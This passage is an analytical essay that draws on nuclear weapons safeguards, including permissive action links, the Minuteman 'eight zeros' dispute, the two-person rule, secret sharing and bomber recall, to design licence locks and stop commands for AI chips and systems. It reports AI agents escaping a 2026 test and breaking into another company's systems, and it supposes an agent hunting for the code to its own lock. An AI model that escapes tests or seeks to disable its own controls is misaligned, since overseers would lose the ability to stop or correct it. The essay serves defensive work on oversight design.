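Wiesner had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear missile meant for use near the front. Nuclear demolition charges, which ground troops would take to their targets, posed a similar problem. According to Anderson, the charges were too small for designers to put a PAL out of reach, so the military stored them in containers that detect tampering.

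Many long-range missiles have PALs that do nothing once the missile is ready for use. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) reports that the locks protect warheads during transit and storage, and that technicians open them before mounting the warheads on missiles in silos and submarines. Other controls then have to prevent an unauthorised launch, and Bellovin notes that the Navy had added one to its submarine missiles by 1997. The public record is patchy, and Elliott lists the PAL type of the submarine warheads as unknown.

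A code lock is less useful on a submarine than at an airfield in Germany, because no foreign soldiers share custody of the submarine's missiles. It is also riskier, because the code may not reach the submarine. Bellovin gives a rate of one bit per minute for the extremely low frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. A twelve-digit number contains about 40 bits, so sending one code at that rate would take about 40 minutes.

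Britain worried that a submarine commander who needed a code from elsewhere might be unable to fire if an attack killed everyone authorized to send it. Its submarines therefore carry the arming material in safes on board. The Soviet Union turned down an American offer of PAL technology in 1971 and, according to Bellovin, preferred to have people watch other people, with the military, the KGB and a political officer sharing control. Pakistan's fear that foreign components could disable its arsenal is another reason to refuse a lock, at least one made by someone else.

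Code locks were therefore most attractive where a weapon was easy to capture and headquarters was easy to contact, and least attractive where the weapon had to work after headquarters was destroyed.

### The eight zeros

The best-known story about these locks concerns the Minuteman missiles in the United States. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer between 1972 and 1974, according to the National Park Service, and later became a prominent critic of nuclear command. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set the locks to 00000000. The launch crews knew the combination, and one step on Blair's checklist was to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled a digit other than zero. Presidents and defense secretaries apparently assumed the locks were working. Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s,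 believed he had personally seen to the locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the House Armed Services Committee asked about the claim that the Minuteman launch code had been eight zeros, and that the Air Force denied such a code had ever enabled a Minuteman.

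Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. A 1973 edition shows a panel with eight numbered wheels and states that they are normally set to zero. The launch checklist has a crew member turn a switch to "enable" but contains no step for entering a code. The manual that took effect in March 1978 is the first to include such a step.

The 1973 manual proves only that zeros were the normal setting. Blair's claim that the wheels stayed at zero during a launch depends on the missing step and on the memories of people who did the job. His strongest evidence is the command's official history for 1977, which describes a programme to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them and sending it only with a launch order. If the crews could launch independently until then, the panel had not been preventing it, whatever digits it showed.

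The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a launch code. Anderson mentions that others regard the zeros as only a use-control code. Elliott observes that eight digits don't match any of the PAL categories that public sources usually describe. The panel was in the launch centre, so it was a different device from the lock inside a warhead. The zeros also didn't let one officer start a war, because the crew still had to turn their launch keys.

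It is also unclear whether Strategic Air Command disobeyed Kennedy. NSAM 160 covered weapons in NATO commands, but the Minuteman missiles were in the United States. *Permissive link for Minuteman* (US Department of Defense, 1963) shows that in August 1963 the Pentagon was still putting off deciding whether to fit them with PALs. According to Nextgov, Blair charged that the zeros violated the spirit of Kennedy's directive. That seems fair, but it's more worrying that a defense secretary could believe for decades that a lock was working when it wasn't.

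Blair explained the 1977 change in two ways. In 2004, he described it after recounting his own campaign to warn the Air Force about terrorists. In 2015, he attributed it to staffing. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer nap while the other kept watch. A real code made up for weakening the rule that two people must watch each other. The official history supports the second explanation. In both Europe and the missile silos, the military accepted a lock once doing so gave it something it wanted.

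### A licence to run

A PAL is a better model for a lock on running an AI system than for a lock on stopping one. The start switch for large computing jobs and Petrie's licensed chips are both locks on running.

A permissive action link (PAL) controls whether someone can start using a weapon, and it doesn't lock again by itself. Blair and colleagues explain that after a president has released the codes, the weapons remain open to unauthorised launch until the National Security Agency issues new codes and couriers take them to each base or submarine. This often takes a full day for land-based missiles, and a submarine can take days or weeks to return to port. An AI system behind such a lock would need permission to start but not to continue, so the lock could not stop it once it was running.

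Encrypting a model's weights has the same limitation. A developer can store the weights encrypted and release the key only to approved machines. Withholding the key later does not stop a copy that is already running, so a licence has to expire if it is to work as a stop.

Petrie's off-switch also improves on the numeric code by using digital signatures, in which one key signs a message and a different, matching key checks it. The chip contains only the checking key, so someone who cuts it open can't learn how to sign a licence. Each licence must also include a random number the chip has just produced, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. Bellovin suspects that the need to authenticate orders under NSAM 160 led American codebreakers to invent digital signatures, though he found no conclusive evidence.

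Designers of AI locks should not copy the PAL's practice of disabling the weapon after several wrong codes. That makes sense for a weapon because only someone who has reached it can enter codes. If a chip received its licences over a network and disabled itself after five bad ones, any hacker who could reach it could cause a wrongful stop. Chips don't need this protection anyway, because an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing a modern digital signature, even with unlimited attempts.

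Physical tampering is harder to prevent. Anderson says that weapon designers assumed a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs to get one that worked. A buyer of AI chips could practise on far more samples. Pay-television pirates have similarly bought dozens of subscriber cards and taken them apart for their secrets. But one unlocked chip is of little use to someone who needs thousands. If each chip takes $20,000 of skilled work to unlock, unlocking 10,000 chips costs $200 million. If the first chip contains a secret that opens all the others, the total is only $20,000. For the same reason, nuclear weapons could not all share a code, and Petrie would spread thousands of separate checks across every chip.

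A chip licence can't stop a dangerous model without also stopping a harmless one on the same machine. The closest nuclear counterpart to a partial shutdown is the selective code, which unlocks only particular weapons. Separate licences for each customer or cluster would let an authority stop part of a data centre, if it knew where the dangerous model was running.

An AI agent might also look for the code to its own lock, a threat nuclear engineers never had to consider with bombs. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 broke into another company's systems just to find answers. A signing key is safest on a machine with no network connection, where people approve each use. That is practical for licences that last a week. Shorter licences make a stop faster, but licences that last a minute need an automatic signing system that is always online, which exposes the key to intruders.

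The eight zeros suggest how AI operators might respond to a lock they dislike. An operator who fears an outage could ask for licences that last a year, stockpile them, or obtain a standing exemption for "critical" work. An inspector could confirm that the chips still contained the lock but, like McNamara, would not know whether it worked in practice. A useful inspection would withhold a licence from some chips without warning and check that they stopped.

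Operators would have less reason to defeat the lock if they gained something from it. For example, a government might allow exports of licensed chips to countries where it bans the sale of ordinary ones. The manufacturer would then want the lock to be convincing so that it could sell there, much as the generals had reason to accept locks because they wanted to keep their weapons near the front. The buyer would gain access to the chips but would still have a motive to tamper with them.

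Adding code locks to AI chips would be slow even with strong support. The American government owned all 7,000 weapons in Europe, gave the locks the highest national priority, and still had old equipment there in 1981. AI chips are far more numerous and have many private owners. Wiesner recommended building an electronic lock into every future weapon so that presidents could always choose to use it. The same approach would suit AI chips, since adding a lock after manufacture is much harder. But a lock gives no protection until it is turned on, and the Minuteman panel was in place for years before it required a real code.

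### When the licence server fails

A licence server is a computer that issues permission to other computers. If it fails, everything that depends on it will eventually stop, however safe the individual systems are. Ordinary software already has this weakness. In December 2018, millions of O2 customers in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day, without anyone having decided to stop the service, because a certificate in Ericsson's network software had expired.

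The damage from a failure depends on both how long chips' licences last and when the chips renew them. Suppose each licence lasts 24 hours and a chip renews it only when it expires. If the expiry times are spread evenly across the day, a six-hour failure stops a quarter of the chips, because 6/24 of the licences expire during it. If every chip renews once an hour instead, each has at least 23 hours left when the failure begins, so the same failure stops none of them.

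Early renewal also delays a deliberate stop. When the authority stops issuing licences, chips that renew at expiry shut down one by one, after 12 hours on average, while chips that renew hourly all run for at least 23 hours and then shut down within the same hour. An authority could reduce this delay by also sending an ordinary stop order, which cooperative operators would obey immediately. The expiring licence would then matter only for operators who ignored the order or never received it.

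Recovering from a long server failure can also be difficult, because every idle chip may request a licence at once and overload the server when it comes back. If the server or the network it uses depends on licensed chips, the server may not be able to restart at all. The signing equipment therefore has to run on hardware without the lock.

Hospitals and power companies would probably want an emergency licence that works without the server. Wiesner offered commanders a similar override in 1962. If circumstances demanded it, headquarters could release the combinations to the officers with the weapons, restoring the earlier level of readiness. Such an override prevents wrongful stops but can quietly become permanent. Emergency licences would be safer if each one expired after a few days and its use automatically alerted the authority.

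### A code on the stop command

If stopping an AI system requires a code and nobody has one that works, the system won't be stopped when it should be. This could happen for ordinary reasons, such as an engineer leaving the company or a software update invalidating the old key.

Faults in a stop code are easy to overlook. The code may go unused for years, and nobody will notice that it no longer works unless someone schedules a test. Every renewal tests a licence to run, and a fault soon becomes obvious because the machines stop. The operator also has little incentive to check a stop code. If it fears losing revenue, it has a reason to defeat a lock on running, but it can neglect a lock on stopping because a broken code will never interrupt the business.

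Limits on wrong guesses would do even more harm here. An attacker who wanted to keep a dangerous system running could trigger the limit with a few false stop commands and lock out the real authority. The system should reject false commands and keep accepting genuine ones.

Narrow stops that an engineer on duty should be able to make alone should not require a secret code, which is the equivalent of setting the lock to eight zeros. Strategic Air Command worried that a lock might delay an urgent order. That was a poor reason to go without a working code on nuclear missiles, but it is a good reason to leave the code off a switch whose mistaken use does little harm.

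A code is more useful on a switch that could shut down a model for millions of customers, because impostors and extortionists would have a reason to use the switch. Several people in different places would need access to the code, so that the model could still be stopped if one of them were absent. Each extra copy would also make the code easier to steal, which is why some systems split a code among several people.

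### Published weights

Both locks fail once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without the software that checked for a licence or received stop commands. The developer might try to build a lock into the model itself by training it to work properly only when a user enters a password. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can remove that behaviour.

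The physical protections of a permissive action link (PAL) don't work for an AI model stored as a file. A weapon that has disabled itself after too many wrong codes has to go back to the factory, but someone who ruins one copy of a model can open another and try again.

Locked chips could still limit what people do with published weights, but mainly for large models. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a well-equipped desktop computer. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at the same precision, and serving it to many users requires data-centre hardware. If that hardware needs a licence to run, an authority could stop large-scale use of the model even though it can't recall the file. Most chips already in data centres have no such lock and could keep running the model until they wear out.

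## The two-person rule and voting among several holders

A code lock does not protect against someone who is entitled to know the code. A launch officer could misuse the code alone, and an engineer who holds the signing key for a fleet of AI chips could do the same with the key. Nuclear forces guard against this with the two-person rule, which requires two qualified people to act together, each able to detect a wrong act by the other.

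### Who counts as the second person

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in their task, so a nearby sentry who can't do this doesn't count as one of the two.

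The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) also requires both people to have passed a personnel screening programme, completed nuclear safety training and been assigned to that task. Each base marks "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical component. A visitor who doesn't qualify needs two qualified escorts.

A violation occurs as soon as one person has the opportunity to tamper, even if they touch nothing. A team member may go out of sight to use a lavatory inside the zone if they can't reach the weapon from there and the rest of the team knows where they are. Opportunity is a practical test because an investigator can establish who was alone in a room much more easily than what they intended.

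The two-person rule also requires team members to immediately stop a wrong act and report it, so a member who watches and says nothing has broken the rule too.

Two people with only provisional clearance can't form a team, nor can someone inside a zone team up with the person controlling entry to it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information from a two-person team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's category for information about how someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authority. The AI equivalent would be to bar an engineer who knows how to disable a company's monitoring from being one of the two people who approve access to its models.

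The military can relax the two-person rule for handling weapons in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. Even then, the never requirement applies, and nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

### In a launch centre and on a submarine

According to the National Park Service, two officers in a Minuteman launch centre must agree that a launch message is authentic before they unlock the red box that holds the two launch keys. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* explains that the key positions are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both. Air Force writer Wiese adds in *The myth of the big red button* that the crew must turn a key and three switches at the same moment. This produces only one "launch vote", and a launch normally needs another crew's vote too. Other crews can override a crew that tries to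 block an authorised launch.

The officers take turns resting during their shift, though the Department of Defense says at least one is always awake. A sleeping officer can't detect anything, so the protection then comes from the distance between the keys and from the codes that Strategic Air Command introduced when it began to allow naps.

*This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war* (Sagalyn, 2015) describes a launch drill aboard the submarine USS Pennsylvania in which the weapons officer, not the captain, held the trigger, a black grip like a joystick. Since October 1997, American submarine crews have also needed a message from outside the submarine before they can use their missiles. Until then, the main obstacle to an unauthorised launch was the number of people who would have had to cooperate.

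Anderson recounts in *Nuclear Command and Control* that during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war had started and that he should fire a nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The requirement for agreement worked because Arkhipov was willing to disagree with the captain. Savitsky was neither a traitor nor a madman, and a code lock would have stopped him only if he had lacked the code.

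The rule stops short of the top of the American system, where the president needs no second signature.

### Screening the holders

The two-person rule gives little protection if both people are drunk, in debt to the same criminal or unwilling to challenge each other. The US military therefore screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) sets out the procedure. A certifying official, usually the unit's commander, reviews a candidate's background investigation and personnel file, and gets advice from medical staff who have read the candidate's health records. The official must also interview the candidate in person, separately from any routine welcome briefing.

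Missile crews, bomber pilots and submarine commanders hold "critical" positions, which require a Top Secret clearance. Guards and drivers who have access to weapons but no technical knowledge of them hold "controlled" positions, which require a lower clearance. Certified Air Force military personnel take a drug test every calendar year. Some people who work with launch codes may also face random polygraph tests.

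Screening continues for as long as someone does the job. Certified people have to report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. A doctor who prescribes a sedative that could impair someone's judgement must make sure the certifying official hears about it immediately. The official can suspend a person from nuclear duties without starting to remove them from the programme, and under the manual, losing certification is not a punishment. This matters because people will hide a drinking problem or a bad week if admitting it ends their career.

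The programme also requires a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Wiese explains that screening removes people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. Screening therefore serves both the always and never requirements, which few nuclear safeguards do.

Screening for the people who hold stop authority over an AI system would have to look for different weaknesses. The nuclear programme treats debt as a danger because it makes people easier to bribe. Someone who can stop a company's main product has a more obvious conflict of interest if they own shares in that company, since every stop could cost them money. If they own shares in a competitor, they have a motive to stop the product unnecessarily. Drug tests and criminal record checks would not reveal either conflict.

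### When several safeguards fail together

If each person who checks something has a one in ten chance of missing a mistake, five people checking separately should all miss it only once in 100,000 times. Anderson uses this calculation to introduce a 2007 incident in which the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota.

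Handlers in the storage area checked the missiles against an outdated schedule. The ground crew began moving them before the inspection was over, and didn't look through the small windows that showed whether the warheads were live. The driver called the identification numbers in to a control centre, where nobody checked them. The navigator inspected only the wing without the live weapons. The bomber flew to Louisiana and stood unguarded for nine hours before anyone noticed the live warheads. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist, and each person could assume that someone else had checked properly.

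Personnel screening hasn't prevented collective lapses either. In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a proficiency test or known about the cheating and not reported it. They had all passed the screening, and their job included reporting one another's misconduct. A rule that relies on colleagues to watch each other is weakest when the whole group regards the misconduct as normal.

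Scott Sagan explains why such failures are hard to prevent by adding safeguards, first in *The Limits of Safety* and more fully in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Backups that look separate may share a hidden weakness, so one event can disable them all. People who know that others are checking may check less carefully. An organisation that feels better protected may also take bigger risks, which offsets the extra safety.

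A safeguard can also create a new danger. The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 had been monitoring an early-warning radar there so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. Sagan points out that if its bombs had exploded in the crash near the radar, the United States would have lost contact with the bomber and the radar at once and detected a nuclear explosion at the site, which would have looked very much like a Soviet attack.

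Adding people also adds potential traitors. If one in a thousand cleared people would misuse their access, a group of ten has about a 1% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of a hundred about a 10% chance. This is a good reason for another Department of Defense rule, which limits the number of people in any nuclear operation to the minimum the work requires. The department also concedes that its layers of protection give no absolute assurance against an accident or an unauthorised act.

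All three of Sagan's mechanisms could affect AI systems. Two reviewers who read the same dashboard will both miss whatever it doesn't show, and either may approve a test because the other already has. A developer that trusts its isolated test environment may take more risks inside it, such as switching off safeguards, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

### The arithmetic of voting

The two-person rule is the simplest case of k-of-n voting, in which an action goes ahead if at least k of n holders agree. If each holder acts with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them act is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

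C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

Suppose each holder votes to stop an AI system with probability 0.9 when a stop is warranted and 0.01 when it isn't. One holder acting alone would miss 10% of the necessary stops. If the ordinary two-person rule applied to a stop order, so that two holders had to agree, the chance of a missed stop would nearly double to 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and the chance of a wrongful stop would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

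A third holder allows a compromise in which two of the three votes are enough to order a stop. When a stop is warranted, exactly two holders vote for it with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, and all three do with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. These sum to 0.972, leaving a 0.028 chance of a missed stop. The last column of the table adds a 0.005 chance that a single forged report deceives all three holders.

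| Votes needed | Missed stop | Wrongful stop | Wrongful stop, with forged reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.001 | 0.0297 | 0.0346 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.0003 | 0.0053 |
| Three of three | 0.271 | 0.000001 | 0.0050 |

If no reports are forged, requiring three votes instead of two makes a wrongful stop about 300 times less likely. If some are forged, the improvement is only about 6%, because nearly all the remaining wrongful stops come from forged reports, which a third signature does not help detect. The extra vote still makes a missed stop almost ten times as likely. An authority worried about forgeries should therefore focus on verifying the report, for example by having one holder check the system's logs while another telephones the company under attack.

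The same problem can cause missed stops. If the alarm has a 2% chance of reaching none of the holders, the chance of a missed stop rises from 0.1% to 2.1% when one vote is enough, and from 2.8% to 4.7% when two are needed. Adding holders who use the same alarm wouldn't reduce that 2%.

If a missed stop is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful one, letting any one of the three holders stop the system is better than requiring two whenever the danger is real in more than about 1% of the cases they consider. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is about 52%. These results depend on invented probabilities, and nobody has measured how often real holders of stop authority would make each kind of mistake. Requiring all three to agree makes sense for launching a nuclear weapon, but it is hard to justify for stopping an AI system on any plausible numbers.

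Requiring unanimity makes a valid order more likely to fail, and nuclear forces reduce this risk by having many crews. A Minuteman squadron has five launch centres with two officers each. Suppose each officer obeys a valid order with probability 0.9 and would join an invalid launch with probability 0.01. A crew then carries out a valid order with probability 0.81 and an invalid one with probability 0.0001. If any two of the five crews can launch, a valid order fails about 0.6% of the time, and the probability of an invalid launch is about one in ten million. The spare crews thus help meet the always requirement, while agreement within each crew helps meet the never requirement. But the calculation assumes that the officers act independently, so it would not hold if all five crews received the same convincing false message.

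An AI company could get some of the same benefit by adding holders without raising the number of votes needed to stop a system. If any two of six holders can stop it, the chance of a missed stop falls from 2.8% to less than 0.01%, and the chance of a wrongful stop rises from 0.03% to about 0.15%. For most systems this would be a good trade, even after allowing for the greater chance that one of the six is corrupt.

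### Splitting the code

A voting rule needs something to enforce it, because anyone who has the full code can ignore the vote. Anderson describes a mathematical solution called secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979. It divides a code into shares so that any k of the n holders can reconstruct it, while fewer than k learn nothing about it.

If any two holders should be able to act together, the code can be the value at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the code is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. Three holders receive one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). The first and third holders can work out that the line rises by 6 as x increases by 2, so its slope is 3, and following it back to x = 0 gives 7. The first holder alone cannot find the code, because a line through (1, 10) can cross the axis at any value. Practical schemes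 use a form of arithmetic in which every code remains equally likely to someone with only one point.

If the scheme uses planes as well as lines, the shares can have different weights. In Anderson's example, two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a British weapon if the prime minister were dead. A similar scheme for stopping an AI system might require either two government officials or one official and two company engineers.

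Secret sharing is poorly suited to repeated use, because whoever assembles the code then knows all of it. Threshold signatures avoid this by letting several holders jointly sign a specific order without putting the key together. They would suit an AI stop better, since a signature on an order to suspend one model for a day could not be used to shut down another.

Anderson warns that when a commander dies, his deputy must not end up with both halves of a key. A company could make the same mistake if one manager covers for two colleagues on holiday and inherits both their votes. Anderson also notes that n, the number of holders, must be large enough for two to be available despite losses in combat. In a company, holders are more likely to be unavailable because they have resigned or their phone batteries are flat.

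### Shutdown by committee

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argue that the overseers of a powerful AI system should be able to shut it down in at least some circumstances, as a fallback if the usual ways of understanding and instructing it fail. When several parties oversee a system, they suggest, a shutdown command should perhaps need every overseer's consent for some systems, while for others any one overseer should perhaps be able to give it.

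They don't say which systems belong in which group. Based on the figures above, a system that could do great harm and that few people depend on should stop when any one overseer orders it. If many people depend on a system, requiring two overseers to agree would be safer than letting one act alone, and requiring all of them to agree would rarely be worth the delay.

Critch and Krueger also propose that competing developers share control of their systems. In their example, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks that the Beta Institute might take with a new technology. Each gives the other some control over how it uses the technology, which could make both less inclined to race. The simplest version is a computer that runs only after several people enter their passwords. Another version physically separates the parts of a trained model and gives one to each party, so that the arrangement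 doesn't depend entirely on cryptography.

Both of these require permission for a system to keep running, which reverses the voting rule. If k of n holders must give permission, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the system by withholding it. An unreachable holder has the same effect as one who refuses. If each of three holders is independently unreachable 10% of the time, a system that needs fresh permission from all three will stop at about 27% of its renewals without anyone deciding to stop it.

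Critch and Krueger recognise that overseers might shut a shared system down so often that it became useless, especially if they disagreed about whether it was working properly. Competitors would also have a commercial motive. Alpha could cite safety to stop Beta's system in the week of a product launch, and Beta could retaliate.

A holder could abuse the power without using it, by threatening to shut down an AI system that a society depends on unless it receives money or political concessions. Critch and Krueger would therefore give access only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and make that access revocable if someone suspects abuse or a security breach. They also see this danger as a general argument against building systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

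If the company controls revocation, it could remove a holder it expects to order a stop. The power to revoke should therefore belong to someone else, and a revocation should not cancel an order the holder has already given.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a general reason to distrust arrangements in which any one person can act. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take some step that affects everyone, such as publishing the details of a dangerous virus, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. Their judgements will vary, and the step will happen if even one of them misjudges it badly enough. In effect, the most enthusiastic person decides, and larger groups will more often act when they shouldn't.

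The same reasoning applies when any one of several people can stop an AI system that the others want to keep running. If each person independently has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a safe system, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 10% with ten people and about 39% with fifty.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that members of such a group should talk to each other before acting. A member who is alone in wanting to act should also consider that the others have probably seen the same evidence and disagreed. The paper's broadest remedy, the principle of conformity, is to defer to what the group as a whole would decide, even when one disagrees. A two-of-three rule enforces some of this deference automatically.

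The unilateralist's curse matters most for acts that nobody can reverse, and a stop can often be undone. If one holder wrongly stops a research model and the others restart it an hour later, the group has lost only an hour. Deferring to the group can also be dangerous in an emergency, because the first person to notice a problem will be alone for a while. For an AI system that is safe to pause, it is better to let any holder stop it and have the group review the decision afterwards.

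Letting one holder stop a system alone doesn't suit systems whose interruption does lasting damage. A stubborn holder could also stop a system again after every restart, turning a reversible stop into a permanent one. One remedy would be for a single holder's stop to lapse after 24 hours unless a second holder confirms it. Stopping the system again on the same evidence would require two votes from the start.

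### Restarting

An automatic restart after 24 hours would be reckless if the first holder was right and the second was merely unreachable. Restarting a potentially dangerous system may be the irreversible step, so the unilateralist's curse applies more strongly to restarting than to stopping.

Suppose three holders have stopped a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If any one of them can restart it, the chance of a wrongful restart is 27.1%. The chance falls to 2.8% if two must agree and to 0.1% if all three must. If the stop was instead a mistake, and each holder has a 99% chance of recognising this, requiring all three to agree would delay the restart only about 3% of the time. On these figures, any one holder should be able to stop a system that nobody urgently needs, and restarting it should require all three to agree.

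OpenAI's agents began to escape the day after the company resumed its tests, which shows how much can depend on the decision to resume. Requiring more signatures might not have changed the outcome, since every signer could have relied on the same mistaken diagnosis. To prevent the escape, someone would have had to find out what had caused the alarm.

When Air Force units find a broken seal on a nuclear component, they must keep control of the weapon system while they investigate and resolve the matter, and they may reseal the component only once they are sure it is intact. The equivalent for an AI system would be to restart it only after someone who had no part in the original test has explained the alarm and confirmed that the fault is gone.

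A strict restart rule makes each wrongful stop last longer. A hospital's software might need a lower threshold for restarting, or a way to restart only its essential functions while the investigation continues.

### Two-person rules at AI companies

AI companies already use versions of the two-person rule, mainly to protect model weights from theft. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among its security controls. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) similarly describes requiring approval from more than one person for access to sensitive resources, including weights.

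These rules sensibly require a second signature for access to the weights, because copying them out of a company may be impossible to reverse, while refusing an engineer access for an afternoon does little harm.

But an approval on a screen is weaker than the nuclear rule. The second person in a no-lone zone watches the whole task and has to intervene if something goes wrong. A colleague who approves a request for access usually sees only the stated reason, not what the requester does afterwards. If dozens of requests arrive each day, approving them can become as automatic as the checks at Minot. A closer equivalent would have the approver watch the session live and be able to end it, at least when someone is handling the weights of a company's most capable models.

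Companies will also be tempted to use an AI system as the second person, since it can read every command without lapses in attention. It might meet the requirement to detect an unauthorised procedure better than a tired engineer. But two copies of one model shouldn't count as two people, because an input that deceives one will probably deceive the other. An AI reviewer also shouldn't decide whether to stop a copy of itself. Nuclear forces won't pair two people who have only provisional clearance, and a company could likewise require at least one human in every pair.

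## Orders that stop nuclear weapons: recall, veto, disablement and destruction in flight

Code locks and the two-person rule make it hard to wrongly start a nuclear attack. Nuclear forces have also needed ways to call off an attack after someone has ordered or begun it, and these more closely resemble an order to stop an AI system. They include a handwritten note, a turn-back point for bombers and a truck parked on a missile silo. The most drastic is a remote-controlled explosive that destroys a missile in flight. The US military puts such explosives on test missiles but has refused to put them on armed ones.

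### Truman's order of August 1945

President Harry Truman gave the first order to stop using nuclear weapons on August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Until then, the bombings had needed no further decision from him. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* traces them to a late-July directive drafted by General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, and approved by the secretary of war and George Marshall, the army chief of staff. Under it, the air force was to bomb one of four listed cities after about August 3, and then drop more bombs on the listed cities as soon as the bombs were ready.

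An open-ended order like this stays in force until someone stops it, and Truman probably knew too little to stop it before Nagasaki. According to the Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, which summarises a book by the historian Alex Wellerstein, he learned only on August 8 that Hiroshima was a city and not a military base, and he didn't realise that a second bomb would be ready within days of the first.

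On August 10, Groves (1945) told Marshall in a memo that the next bomb was ahead of schedule and should be ready for the first suitable weather after August 17 or 18. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. Japan had offered to surrender early that morning, which Knight-Boyle thinks probably influenced the decision. Truman told his cabinet that the war would go on at its present intensity, but without atomic bombs. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible.

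Marshall's short reply to Groves reversed the default. Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, contrasts it with the July directive, under which the air force would have used each new bomb unless someone objected. After August 10, a bomb would stay unused unless the president approved it. A message from one general to another was enough to hold back the third bomb because its final components hadn't yet left New Mexico.

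Someone stopping an AI system may also have to choose between cancelling one act and withdrawing a standing permission. Suppose a company lets an agent start a new job whenever the last one finishes. Ending only the job that caused concern leaves that permission in place, so the agent will start another without anyone deciding that it should. A stop order should therefore state whether it also covers work that hasn't begun and, if so, who must give new approval for that work.

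### Bombers that turned back

In the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command adopted a similar default for bombers in the air. Bombers on the ground were easy to destroy, so commanders wanted them to take off at the first sign of an attack, before anyone could be sure the warning was real. Under a procedure that became known as fail-safe, crews flew towards their targets as far as a set point outside Soviet territory. If they hadn't received a coded order to attack by then, they turned back.

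Because crews turned back at a set point unless they received an attack order, they didn't need a recall message. A bomber would come home even if its radio was broken or its commanders were dead. This let the president launch the bombers to protect them without committing himself to a war. But an enemy who could jam the attack order could prevent the attack. And once a crew had received the order and flown past the turn-back point, only a message that got through could bring it back.

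Elliott explains that the earliest bombs kept their nuclear material in a separate capsule, which the crew inserted on the way to the target and removed before landing if the mission was called off. From 1952 some aircraft carried bombs on their wings, where the crew couldn't reach them, so the crew controlled a screw-jack that moved the capsule. The United States gave up this method in 1957 and began building sealed weapons.

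An AI agent could also have a turn-back point, a set stage of a task where it would stop unless a person told it to continue. This point can come just before the first step that nobody can reverse, such as sending money or deleting a customer's records, whereas a licence expires at a set time whatever the system is doing. It also has to be somewhere the agent can safely pause, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may do more damage than one that finishes.

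The bomber procedure relied on the crew to turn back. An AI agent may ignore an instruction to wait, so something outside the agent has to enforce it, for example by withholding the password for the next step. An operator who recalls an agent should also cancel the credentials and scheduled tasks it has acquired, just as the early crews had to take out the capsule.

### Vetoes in the Minuteman force

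A missile can't turn back after launch, so in the Minuteman force the veto comes before it. A launch needs a second vote, which can come from another crew or an airborne command centre, according to the National Park Service. A crew that sees another launch centre trying to fire without authority can send a command that inhibits the launch.

Other crews can override this veto, as Wiese explains, so one traitor or panicked crew can't keep the missiles in their silos during a war. The inhibit command therefore works well against a lone rogue crew but poorly against a group. This suits both the always and the never requirements as long as most crews are loyal.

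A limited veto could work well for an AI service that hospitals depend on. Any one holder of stop authority could suspend the service, and three others together could restart it immediately, so a saboteur among the holders could cause only a short outage. The veto would be a poor arrangement for an experimental model with no users, because the people most eager to override a stop would probably be those with a deadline.

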